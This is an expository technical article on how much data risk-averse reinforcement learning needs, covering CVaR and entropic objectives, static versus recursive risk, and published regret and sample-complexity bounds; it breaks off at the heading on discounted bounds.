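# Sample efficiency of risk-averse reinforcement learning and its effect on real-world use

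## What risk-averse reinforcement learning optimises and how its data needs are counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most methods maximise the average result. Risk-averse reinforcement learning also aims to keep the worst results tolerable, because in driving, surgery or investment a strategy with an excellent average can still be unacceptable if it goes badly wrong one time in a hundred. Sample efficiency describes how much experience the agent needs before it acts well. Risk aversion usually reduces it, because the agent rarely encounters the bad outcomes that matter most. The size of the reduction depends on what the agent maximises and what counts as a unit of experience.

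### Returns and the risk-neutral objective

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position of a vehicle, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. Following a policy for one episode produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the sum of the rewards is the return. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe the size of an MDP by its number of states S, number of actions A and horizon. The horizon is either a fixed number of steps H or, where a discount factor γ below one shrinks later rewards, the "effective horizon" 1/(1 − γ).

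Because the environment is random, the same policy gives different returns in different episodes. The risk-neutral objective is the expected return, and it has a very convenient property. To average over whole episodes, one can first average over what follows each possible next state and then average those averages. Mathematicians call this the tower property, and it gives the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] },

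where V(s) is the best expected return from state s, r(s, a) the immediate reward and s′ the random next state. The agent can work out its best action in a state without knowing how it got there, and every observed step carries some information about V. Much of the trouble with risk aversion starts from losing this property.

### Three ways to measure bad outcomes

Value at risk (VaR) at risk level α is the α-quantile of the return X, meaning the smallest value z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least α. VaR is the upper end of the worst fraction α of outcomes, and conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over that fraction. At α = 1, CVaR equals the mean return, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible return. Banking regulators have adopted CVaR as a standard, which is partly why it is popular in reinforcement learning.

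The definition as a tail average is easy to read but awkward to optimise, since the tail moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, dealt with this in portfolio selection by a technique that computes VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. It rests on the formula

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)+] / α },

where (b − X)+ is the shortfall of the return below a threshold b, and zero if there is no shortfall. The maximum occurs at b = VaR. For any fixed b, what remains is a plain expectation, and reinforcement learning knows how to handle expectations.

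The entropic risk measure, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], uses every outcome but gives low returns more weight than high ones, and a larger β increases the difference. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows by a series expansion that, for small β, the measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. Papers differ in the sign they give β and in whether they measure costs or rewards. Here, higher values are always better and a positive β means risk-averse.

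An agent might have to choose between two routes. Route A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and crashes, returning −10, with probability 0.05. Route B always returns 7.

| Objective | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 7 | A |
| VaR, α = 0.10 | 10 | 7 | A |
| CVaR, α = 0.10 | 0 | 7 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −10 | 7 | B |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | about −4.0 | 7 | B |

The worst 5% of trips on route A are the crashes, so CVaR at 0.05 is −10. The worst 10% are half crashes and half ordinary trips, which average to zero, so CVaR at 0.10 is 0. The formula with b gives the same answer for α = 0.10. With b = 10, the only shortfall is 20, which occurs with probability 0.05, so the expected shortfall is 1 and CVaR is 10 − 1/0.10 = 0.

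VaR at 0.10 is a poor measure of risk here. The crash has a probability below 0.10, so it lies entirely below the quantile, and VaR would still be 10 if the loss were a thousand times larger. CVaR changes with the size of the loss.

In this example, the preferred route changes at α = 1/3 under CVaR and at β ≈ 0.11 under the entropic measure, so a mildly risk-averse agent still takes route A. The variance approximation is nearly exact at β = 0.01 (8.905 against a true value of 8.899), but at β = 0.5 it gives 4.25 when the true value is about −4.0. The approximation fails at β = 0.5 because a crash has about 22,000 times the weight of a normal trip in the exponential average, and a variance term cannot capture this.

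The risk level also affects behaviour over many steps. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, computed CVaR-optimal betting for a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. At α = 0.877, the gambler bets everything on each game and finishes with either 160 units or nothing. At α = 0.025, the gambler never bets and keeps the 5 units. As α falls between these two levels, the spread of final capital narrows in stages.

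### Risk of the whole episode and risk at every step

In a one-shot choice there is only one place to apply a risk measure. In an episode of many steps there are at least two. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total return. Recursive risk, which other authors call iterated, nested or dynamic, applies it again at each step to everything still to come. Ruszczyński (2009), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, gave the recursive approach its dynamic programming equations, using what the paper calls Markov risk measures. In the Bellman equation, the risk measure simply takes the place of the expectation:

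V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′)) },

with ρ standing for CVaR, the entropic measure or another suitable choice. The best action again depends only on the current state.

Static and recursive CVaR can give very different values. Suppose the agent takes route A twice, with independent outcomes and no discounting, and α is 0.05. Two crashes give a total of −20 with probability 0.0025, and exactly one crash gives a total of zero. The static CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of pairs of trips, which is −1. The recursive calculation assigns −10 to the second trip, then −10 to the first, for a total of −20, which occurs on average once in 400 pairs. Because recursive CVaR takes a tail average at every step, it can approach a worst-case analysis over a long episode even at a moderate α.

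For the entropic measure without discounting, the static and recursive versions coincide, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state this equivalence for a wider family of measures that includes CVaR, but it fails for CVaR, as the −1 and −20 above show. With discounting, even the entropic versions differ. In an example that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz take from Jaquette, an agent repeatedly picks one of two gambles. The riskier one pays 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 otherwise. With β = 1 and a discount factor of one half per step, the recursive agent takes the safer gamble every time. Solving the static problem gives the safer gamble once and the riskier one ever after, because discounting makes the later stakes so small that the agent is nearly risk-neutral about them.

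Static risk is easier to interpret, because an operator can check "the average of the worst 5% of episodes" against records. Recursive risk keeps the agent cautious at every step and is much easier to plan with. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, say that the two formulations are not directly comparable and that the choice depends on the application. A data requirement proved for one is therefore little guide to the data requirement of the other.

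### Why static CVaR needs a memory

Suppose the agent now chooses between the two routes on the second leg of a longer trip. It has no choice on the first leg, where it loses 30 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The objective is the static CVaR of the total over both legs at α = 0.10.

Every trip that loses 30 on the first leg falls in the worst tenth whatever the agent does next, because even the best of them ends lower than a trip that starts cleanly and then crashes. These trips make up half of the worst tenth, and the worst of the trips that started cleanly make up the other half. After a loss of 30, only the average matters, so the agent should take route A, which has a mean of 9. After a clean first leg, a crash would lower the average of the worst tenth, so the agent should take route B. This plan gives a CVaR of (−21 + 7)/2 = −7, compared with −8 for always taking B and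 −15 for always taking A.

The two situations have the same location, actions and probabilities ahead, but they call for different routes, so a rule based only on the present state cannot achieve −7. Solving a separate CVaR problem at each step also fails to find the plan, because the second leg on its own has a CVaR of 0 by route A and 7 by route B, so the agent would choose B every time. An agent that recomputed its objective after losing 30 would therefore abandon its own plan, which economists and control theorists call time inconsistency. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difficulty to most static risk measures lacking the tower property.

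(One may well dislike the plan. It has the agent take chances precisely when things have already gone wrong, and a hospital might prefer the recursive version for that reason alone.)

Bäuerle and Ott showed that the agent does not need its full history to act optimally. One extra number is enough. Start from the formula with b and hold b fixed: the task is then to minimise the expected shortfall of the total below b. After each reward r, the agent replaces b by b − r, so that b always states how much return is still missing. (With discounting it also divides by γ.) The pair (s, b) is the augmented state, and ordinary step-by-step planning works on it. In the undiscounted form that Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use, the equation is

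V(s, b) = min over a of E[V(s′, b − r)],

with V equal to the remaining shortfall (b)+ when the episode ends. An outer search then picks the best starting b.

In the trip example, the best starting value is b = 7. If the first leg brings no loss, b stays at 7. Route B then leaves no shortfall and route A leaves an expected shortfall of 0.85, so the agent takes B. After a loss, b rises to 37, which neither route can reach. Route B leaves a shortfall of 30 and route A an expected 28, so the agent takes A. The expected shortfall over the whole trip is 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, which gives 7 − 1.4/0.10 = −7, as before.

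Adding the tally b to the state makes even a small MDP infinite, because b is continuous, unless the designer rounds it. Each candidate for the starting b also requires solving a separate planning problem. Bäuerle and Ott found that the outer function of b is in general not convex, so simple descent may miss the best starting value. Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that all the reward in the augmented problem arrives at the end of the episode, and learning from such sparse signals is slow.

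Researchers therefore looked for a more compact memory, and from 2015 many algorithms tracked a running risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the tally. In the trip example, the level rises from 0.10 to 1 after the loss, which makes the agent risk-neutral, and falls to about 0.05 after a clean leg. The method finds the right plan there, but Hau and colleagues constructed a small MDP in which it returns a suboptimal policy however finely one divides the risk levels. The underlying formula correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but the optimising version swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is not always valid. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an MDP where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level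 of interest. The reward tally avoids these failures, and the later guarantees for static CVaR build on it.

### Units of data

The simplest units are the environment step and the trajectory, which consists of H steps. Authors do not always count the same unit. The doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a single transition as a sample when the agent queries a simulator or reads a log, but an entire episode as a sample when the agent interacts online. Two papers can therefore report the same number of samples even though their numbers of environment steps differ by a factor of H.

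The scale of the rewards also matters. Wang and colleagues normalise the whole return to lie between 0 and 1, whereas Chen and colleagues normalise each reward, so returns can reach H or 1/(1 − γ). An error of 0.1 is a tenth of the range under the first scaling, but only a thousandth under the second if returns can reach 100.

Theorists usually measure a learning algorithm by its sample complexity or its regret. Sample complexity is the number of samples the algorithm needs in order to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose objective lies within ε of the best. Regret is the total shortfall over K episodes of learning, where each episode's shortfall for CVaR is the best achievable CVaR minus the CVaR of the policy the agent used. This shortfall depends on the policy and not on the return the agent happened to get, so at α = 0.05 every trip by route A adds 7 − (−10) = 17 to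 the regret, including the 95% of trips that end well.

Low regret is a more demanding goal than low sample complexity, because regret includes the losses from mistakes the agent makes while it learns. Sample complexity leaves these out, so it is a better measure for training in a simulator than for training a car on a public road. An algorithm with low regret also yields a good final policy, since one can pick at random among the policies it used, as Wang and colleagues note. An algorithm that yields a good final policy does not necessarily have low regret.

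The amount of data needed also depends on how the agent can obtain it. With a generative model, a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a random next state, the agent does not need to explore. In online interaction, it must start each episode at the beginning and reach the states it needs to learn about through its own actions. Many practical simulators fall between these two cases because they can restart only from states the agent has already visited. In offline learning, the agent receives a fixed log from an earlier policy and cannot try other actions, so it depends on how well the log covers the situations that matter. A generative model can simulate online interaction, so learning online requires at least as much data as learning with a generative model.

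Even the generative model has an important limit for risk-averse learning, because the agent can choose where to sample but the outcome is still random. An agent that queries route A repeatedly sees a crash in one query out of twenty on average, just as it would on the road. Twenty queries pass without a crash 36% of the time, and the agent then has no evidence from those queries that route A is dangerous.

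Because the worst outcomes are rare, any algorithm that samples the environment as it is needs a minimum amount of data, which for CVaR grows in proportion to 1/α. The algorithms themselves can add to this requirement. The common CVaR policy gradient samples a batch of trajectories and, as Luo and Delage describe, updates the policy with only the worst fraction α of them, so at α = 0.05 it discards 95% of the trajectories. Training can also stall, because the update is zero when the worst trajectories all have the same return, and a larger batch of the same kind does not help.

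## How much data learning a CVaR-optimal policy requires

The sample requirement already includes a factor of 1/α when the agent only estimates the CVaR of one fixed policy. Learning the best policy multiplies this requirement by the number of states and actions, and recursive CVaR can increase it further.

### Estimating the CVaR of one policy

Suppose the agent records n trajectories with returns X between 0 and 1. It can estimate CVaR with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula by setting b to the VaR, averaging the shortfall (b − X)+ over the trajectories, dividing that average by α and subtracting the result from b.

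Returns fall below this b with probability at most α. The shortfall is therefore zero in at least a fraction 1 − α of episodes, and it never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most α. An average of n independent shortfalls then has a typical error of at most √(α/n), and dividing by α gives

error in CVaR ≈ √(α/n) / α = 1/√(αn).

The agent needs n ≈ 1/(αε²) trajectories to reduce the error to ε. Because bad outcomes are rare, the variance shrinks by a factor of α, but CVaR's division by α multiplies the squared error by 1/α², so the net factor is 1/α.

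| Risk level α | Trajectories for ε = 0.1, up to constants | Trajectories among the worst α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 |

The agent needs about 100 outcomes from the tail at any risk level α, so at α = 0.01 it needs about 10,000 outcomes in total.

In practice the agent does not know the VaR and must estimate b from the same data. Estimating b does not change the rate. Wang and colleagues proved an error bound for the estimated CVaR that holds for any bounded return, whereas earlier results required a continuous distribution.

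The table compares worst cases, and the comparison can differ for a particular policy. If route A from the example above is rescaled so that a crash returns 0 and a normal trip returns 1, estimating its mean with a typical error of 0.1 takes about 5 trips, while estimating its CVaR at α = 0.10 with the same error takes about 475. The ratio is 1/α² = 100 rather than 10 because nearly all trips on route A return the same amount, which makes its mean unusually easy to estimate.

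### Why no algorithm can avoid the factor

The samples contain too little information for a better estimator to help. Wang and colleagues showed this with a multi-armed bandit, a one-step problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of A actions (arms) and receives a random reward.

If one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − α and 0 otherwise, its worst α of outcomes are all failures, so its CVaR is 0. If another arm succeeds with probability 1 − α + g, its worst α of outcomes consist of α − g failures and g successes, so its CVaR is g/α. A small difference g in success rates therefore becomes a difference of g/α in CVaR, which is much larger when α is small.

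At α = 0.05 and g = 0.005, the arms fail 5% and 4.5% of the time, and their CVaRs are 0 and 0.1. To get within 0.1 of the best CVaR, an agent must tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 4.5%. The observed failure rate over n pulls fluctuates by about √(α/n), so n must be at least about α/g², which is 2,000. With ε = g/α, this bound is again 1/(αε²). The formal proof replaces the fluctuation argument with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much each sample helps to tell two distributions apart and is of order g²/α per pull here.

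Over K episodes, the agent can pull each of the A arms about K/A times on average, too few to detect a CVaR difference smaller than about √(A/(αK)). If one arm is better by that amount, the agent will fail to choose it in a sizeable share of the episodes, so its regret will be of order √(AK/α). Wang and colleagues proved that, for α below 1/2 and large enough K, for every algorithm there is a bandit on which its expected regret is at least √((A − 1)K/α)/(24e).

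For problems with many steps, they arranged the states as a tree with rewards only at the end. Each action in a bottom state then works like a separate arm, which gives about SA arms and a regret of order

√(SAK/α), compared with √(SAK) in the risk-neutral case.

The horizon H does not appear because the whole return lies between 0 and 1. The CVaR regret expression is only 4.5 times the risk-neutral one at α = 0.05 and 10 times at α = 0.01, but the difference in data is larger. For the average regret per episode to fall to ε, K must reach about SA/(αε²), which is 20 times the risk-neutral number of episodes at α = 0.05 and 100 times at α = 0.01.

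### CVaR-UCBVI

Wang and colleagues also designed an algorithm for static CVaR that comes close to this limit. CVaR-UCBVI adapts UCBVI, a risk-neutral method that combines upper confidence bounds with value iteration. It assumes that the agent knows the reward distributions but not the transition probabilities. In each episode, the agent

1. estimates the transition probabilities from its counts of past transitions;
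2. works backwards from the last step to estimate the smallest achievable expected shortfall from every augmented state (s, b), subtracting a bonus that is larger for actions it has rarely tried;
3. picks the starting b that maximises b minus the estimated shortfall divided by α;
4. plays the episode, updating b after each reward.

Because of the bonus, the estimated shortfall is, with high probability, no larger than the true minimum. The best CVaR therefore looks at least as high as it really is, and actions with little data look attractive. The agent tries them and either does well or collects the data that corrects its estimate. (Optimism is a strange way for a cautious agent to explore. The regret bound limits the total shortfall in CVaR over all the episodes, but it does not stop the agent from trying something dangerous in any one of them.)

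Tracking b requires extra computation but hardly any extra data. The rule for updating b after a reward is known exactly, so a transition the agent observes at one value of b is equally informative about all the others. The designer rounds rewards to a grid to make planning feasible.

The regret depends on how tightly the designer can set the bonus. The simplest bonus, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is proportional to 1/√N after N tries of an action and allows for a shortfall that varies over its whole range. It gives regret of order √(SAHK)/α. The Bernstein bonus uses the estimated variance of the future shortfall, so it is small wherever the next state makes little difference. The single-step variances add up to the variance of one episode's total shortfall, which removes the factor √H. Bounding that variance crudely by 1 gives √(SAK)/α.

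This bound still has a factor of 1/α, while the lower bound has 1/√α. At α = 0.05, that is the difference between needing 400 times as many episodes as risk-neutral learning and needing 20 times as many. Closing this gap requires showing that the variance of the shortfall is about α, as in the calculation for a fixed policy. But that calculation set b to the VaR, and the algorithm has only an estimate of b. Wang and colleagues had to assume that every policy's return has a continuous distribution with a density bounded away from zero to show that the estimate is close enough.

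Routes A and B break that assumption, as does any task that ends in either success or failure. Better estimation of the VaR cannot replace the assumption in general, because more data does not always make the estimate more accurate. For example, a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has a median of 0 by the definition used here, but the sample median of an odd number of tosses is 1 half the time, no matter how many tosses there are.

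### The rate without the continuity assumption

Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proved in August that the same algorithm, with the same Bernstein bonus, attains the 1/√α rate for every return distribution. The proof bounds the average shortfall directly instead of trying to locate the VaR, and the argument takes only a few lines.

The algorithm picks the starting b that maximises b minus 1/α times the estimated shortfall. At b = 0 this quantity is 0, because rewards are never negative and so there can be no shortfall. It is therefore at least 0 at the b the algorithm picks, so the estimated shortfall is at most αb, and hence at most α because b is at most 1. The true average shortfall is then at most α plus the estimation error. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than itself, so its variance is no larger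 than its average. The variance is thus at most α plus an error whose total over K episodes grows more slowly than K.

Chen illustrates the point with a return that is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise. Every b between 0 and 1 then gives the same value of the objective, so no single b is correct. Even at b = 1, the variance is α(1 − α), which is small enough for the proof.

Up to constants and logarithms, the full regret bound is

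√(SAK/α) + (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/α.

The leading term matches the lower bound, so the long-run rate for static CVaR is settled. The other terms still contain the factor 1/α. They grow more slowly with K but start out much larger. Chen calculates that the leading term dominates only once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α.

Those thresholds are high even for a toy problem. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, the larger one is 6.4 billion episodes, 400 times the 16 million it would be at α = 1. The theorem guarantees nothing at 80,000 episodes, where the leading term alone would bring the average regret down to 0.1. The remaining terms add up to more than 200,000 at that point, while the total regret cannot exceed 80,000 when returns lie between 0 and 1. An actual run may do far better than the bound, but the theory does not yet show that, at realistic amounts of data, risk aversion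 increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of only 1/α.

Rounding the rewards adds another term, which Chen gives as KHη/α for a grid of spacing η. This term stays below the leading term only if η is smaller than about √(SAα/K)/H, so a smaller α requires a finer grid and more computation.

### CVaR as worst-case reweighting

Work on recursive CVaR relies on a different formula for the same measure:

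CVaR_α(X) = min over w of E[wX], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

CVaR is the average return after an imagined opponent changes the outcome probabilities to do the most harm, without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. On route A at α = 0.10, the opponent can raise the probability of a crash from 0.05 to 0.50, which makes returns of 10 and −10 equally likely, so the average is 0. At α = 0.05, the opponent can make the crash certain, so the average is −10. Both results match the tail averages in the earlier table.

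The same picture explains why two trips on route A have a static CVaR of −1 but a recursive CVaR of −20. With static CVaR, the limit of 1/α applies to the probability of the whole trajectory. At α = 0.05, the opponent can raise the probability of two crashes from 0.0025 to 0.05 and must spread the rest over better trajectories. With recursive CVaR, the limit applies separately at each step, so the opponent can make both crashes certain, which multiplies the probability of that trajectory by 400.

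A recursive CVaR problem is therefore a robust decision process, in which the planner knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set and assumes an opponent will pick the worst ones. Static CVaR also has a robust version, but there a single limit applies to the opponent's choices across all steps, so the planner cannot treat each step separately.

### Recursive CVaR with a generative model

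Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, used the link to robust decision processes to bound how much data is needed for discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Their algorithm draws the same number of next states for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities, and then solves the recursive Bellman equation for the estimated model. The table gives the total number of samples up to constants and logarithms, where p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability.

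| Objective | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Recursive CVaR, any α | (1 − γα)SA / ((1 − γ)⁴αε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴α²ε²) |
| Recursive CVaR, α ≥ γ | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Recursive CVaR, α ≤ p_min | SA / p_min | SA / p_min |

At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the general bounds imply that learning a CVaR-optimal policy takes between about 190 and 4,000 times as much data as learning a risk-neutral one. The two take the same order of magnitude of data when α is at least γ, but at γ = 0.9 that requires an α of at least 0.9, which makes the agent barely risk-averse.

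For small α, two separate effects increase the amount of data required. One is an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. Risk-neutral learning avoids this factor because the variances of the single steps add up to the variance of the whole return. Recursive CVaR loses this advantage because the data come from the real transition probabilities while the value depends on the reweighted ones. The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor when α is fixed below 1 and the horizon is long.

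The other effect is the dependence on α, where the bounds disagree. The upper bound contains 1/α² because its proof divides the error in the expected shortfall by α and bounds that error with Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how rarely a shortfall occurs. The lower bound's proof uses nearly the same pair of success probabilities as the bandit proof, close to 1 − α, and gives 1/α. The calculation for a fixed policy suggests that 1/α is the correct factor, since the variance of a one-step shortfall is also proportional to α. Deng and colleagues do not resolve the difference.

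### General risk measures and the limits of learnability

Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, treated CVaR as one member of a larger family. An optimised certainty equivalent has the form

max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a concave utility function. Setting u(t) to t/α for negative t and to zero otherwise gives back CVaR, and other choices give the entropic measure and a mean-variance criterion. Their algorithm also estimates a model and plans in it. For recursive objectives, it needs on the order of SA·u(−1/(1 − γ))² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples to learn a good policy.

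The amount of data required depends on u(−1/(1 − γ)), the penalty for the largest possible shortfall. For CVaR, this penalty equals −1/(α(1 − γ)), which again gives a factor of 1/α² but a worse dependence on the horizon than Deng and colleagues obtained. For the entropic measure, the penalty grows exponentially with the horizon.

Mortensen and Talebi also state a lower bound for CVaR proportional to 1/α², which would mean that the upper bounds have the right dependence on α. But the proof does not support this bound at small α. It sets the success probability to (1 + α)/2, while an earlier step requires at least 1 − α, and both conditions hold only if α is at least 1/3. At α = 0.05, the arms in the proof would fail about 47% of the time, so each arm's worst 5% of outcomes would all be failures and every arm would have the same CVaR. With a success probability that meets the requirement, the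 same construction gives a bound proportional to 1/α, which matches the older lower bound.

Their result on which measures an agent can learn at all does not depend on this step. Apart from utilities that reduce to the plain average, a finite number of samples suffices for all problems of a given size exactly when the utility u is finite everywhere. The worst possible return, which is the limit of CVaR as α goes to zero, does not meet this condition because its utility is minus infinity for any shortfall. For example, suppose one action always succeeds and another fails once in a billion tries. Their worst outcomes differ by a fixed amount, but no reasonable number of samples distinguishes the two actions. Since the failure can be made rarer still, no finite number of samples suffices for all such problems.

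This is consistent with the last row of the table above, where the requirement is finite and does not depend on ε, because the bound in that row, SA/p_min, grows without limit as p_min shrinks. The row covers what Du, Wang and Huang called the worst-path problem in 2022. If α is no larger than p_min, CVaR at each step is the value of the worst next state that can occur, so the agent only has to see every possible next state once. On route A, it needs to observe only one crash, and about 90 queries bring the chance of missing it below 1%. After 90 queries without a crash, the agent can rely on the guarantee only if there is other evidence that crashes are not much rarer than one in twenty.

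The worst-path result also means that, in a fixed problem with a generative model, the amount of data required stops growing once α falls below p_min. The 1/α lower bound keeps growing as α falls because its proof builds a new problem for each α, with bad transitions rarer than α.

### Recursive CVaR without a simulator

The generative model matters more for recursive CVaR than for static CVaR. Du, Wang and Huang studied recursive CVaR in online episodes of H steps. Deng and colleagues convert these results into a lower bound of A/(ε²α^(H−1)) and an upper bound that contains 1/α^(H+1).

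The exponent comes from the opponent's power at every step. If each step has a bad transition of probability α, the recursive value depends entirely on the path where every bad transition occurs. The agent needs about 1/ε² visits per action to learn the best action at the end of that path, which it reaches once in 1/α^(H−1) episodes. At α = 0.05 and H = 5, that is once in 160,000. With a generative model, the agent can query the final state directly instead of waiting to reach it. Static CVaR avoids this growth even online, because it limits the reweighting of a whole trajectory to a factor of 1/α, so a trajectory that occurs once in 160,000 episodes has little weight.

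### Static risk measures with a generative model

For static measures, Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control with Static Risk Measures*, derived a similarly general result for episodes of T stages, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Like Bäuerle and Ott, they add a running total to the state. At each step, they apply the change in the penalty caused by the latest cost, rather than applying the whole penalty at the end of the episode. These changes add up to the same total, so the planning problem stays equivalent, but the agent receives a signal at every step.

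Optimising a policy then takes on the order of SA·T⁴L²/ε² samples, where L is the fastest rate at which the penalty can grow with the total cost. Evaluating a given policy takes on the order of SA·T³L²/ε², provided its choices change smoothly with the running total. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so the general bound again contains 1/α². The bound treats every trajectory as if it reached the steepest part of the penalty, although only a fraction α of them need do so. It is useful for measures that nobody has analysed individually, but for CVaR the Bernstein argument gives a better long-run rate.

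Chávez and Li also considered stochastic optimal control, where the designer knows how the system responds to a disturbance but not how the disturbance is distributed. The factor SA then drops out and the requirement becomes T⁵L²/ε², because every observed disturbance is informative about all states at once. This could greatly reduce the data needed for a machine with well-understood physics.

They also applied the method to other forms of reweighting, which limit a total penalty that rises with the size of the weights instead of capping the weights themselves. If the penalty grows at most linearly as the weights become very large, the problem becomes statistically intractable. Mortensen and Talebi's impossibility result has much the same cause. In both cases, the opponent can give substantial weight to events so rare that the agent will never observe them. CVaR remains learnable because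 it caps the weights at 1/α.

### What the bounds assume

All of these results apply to problems with a finite and fairly small table of states and actions, where the agent learns about each entry separately. A bound proportional to S is of little use for a car that steers by camera images, because it almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Wang and colleagues expect their techniques to extend to problems with linear structure and consider richer models a challenge. How much data a neural network needs depends on how well it generalises between states, which the bounds don't account for.

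The lower bounds also describe the hardest problem of a given size, and many problems need less data. With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, routes A and B have CVaRs of 0.50 and 0.85 at α = 0.10. This difference of 0.35 takes on the order of 80 trips to detect, while a difference of 0.1 takes on the order of 1,000.

The 1/α factor depends on ordinary sampling, in which bad outcomes occur at their natural rate. The bandit proof counts how much information each such draw contains. If an engineer can make a simulator produce crashes more often, and knows by how much, each draw contains more information, and the engineer can reweight the results to match the natural rate. The lower bounds, even those for a generative model, do not cover this case.

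## Why entropic risk can make the data requirement exponential

CVaR's data requirement grows in proportion to 1/α because it never multiplies the probability of an outcome by more than 1/α. The entropic measure also gives bad outcomes extra weight, but the limit on that weight depends on how widely returns can vary. If returns lie between 0 and H, the factor exp(−βX) is 1 for the worst return and exp(−βH) for the best, so the worst outcome can count exp(βH) times as much as the best. At β = 0.2 and H = 100, that ratio is about 485 million.

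### How a rare failure dominates the average

Suppose an episode returns 0 with probability p and H otherwise. Its entropic value is

−(1/β) log( p + (1 − p) exp(−βH) ).

The failure contributes p inside the logarithm, and the success contributes about exp(−βH). These terms are equal when p is about exp(−βH), and a failure that rare lowers the entropic value by (log 2)/β. At β = 0.2 and H = 100, a failure that happens once in 485 million episodes lowers the entropic value from 100 to 96.5, while the mean falls by only 0.0000002.

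The learner has to observe such failures or rule them out. After a million episodes without a failure, a failure probability of one in a million is still plausible, so the entropic value could be anywhere between about 69 and 100. In general, after n episodes without a failure, the value could still be as low as (log n)/β.

Comparing two actions gives the rate more exactly. Near p = exp(−βH), a small change Δ in the failure probability changes the entropic value by about Δ exp(βH)/(2β). If the values of two actions differ by ε, their failure probabilities differ by only 2βε exp(−βH). Telling the actions apart takes about p/Δ² samples, as in the CVaR bandit, which comes to

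exp(βH) / (4β²ε²).

More common failures are easier to learn about because they appear sooner, and much rarer ones hardly affect the entropic risk value. The data requirement is therefore enormous but finite, whereas no finite number of samples is enough to learn the worst possible return.

### The regret bound for online learning

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to prove that the cost is exponential for an agent that learns from episodes. Their hard problem for a risk-averse agent is a bandit with two arms that each pay 0 or H, where the worse arm pays 0 with probability exp(−βH). For large K and H, they give a lower bound on regret of order

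(exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β| · √(T log T),

where T = KH is the total number of steps. The exponent is half the one in the sample count because regret grows with the square root of the number of samples needed. (The factor √(T log T) is doubtful. The proof arrives at √(K log K), and it gets the logarithm by applying a result about a fixed pair of arms to arms that grow more alike as K increases. The exponential factor does not depend on either step.)

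Fei and colleagues point out that the logarithm in the entropic measure returns the objective to the scale of the rewards, so the objective lies between 0 and H for any β. The exponential is therefore not an effect of units, and regret can never exceed KH, even for an agent that learns nothing. The proof also requires K to be larger than roughly exp(βH), so the bound describes very long runs. In shorter runs, the agent may never find out which arm is better.

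Fei and colleagues also designed two algorithms, but their regret bounds contain the factor (exp(3|β|H²) − 1)/(|β|H²), whose exponent grows with the square of the horizon. At β = 0.1 and H = 10, this factor is about 10¹², compared with 3 in the risk-neutral limit. Much of this increase was avoidable. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, explain that errors compound over the horizon when an analysis converts back to ordinary values at every step. In 2021, Fei and other co-authors made the exponent proportional to H by working throughout with the exponentiated values, for which each step of the Bellman equation is a plain expectation.

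### The discounted bounds

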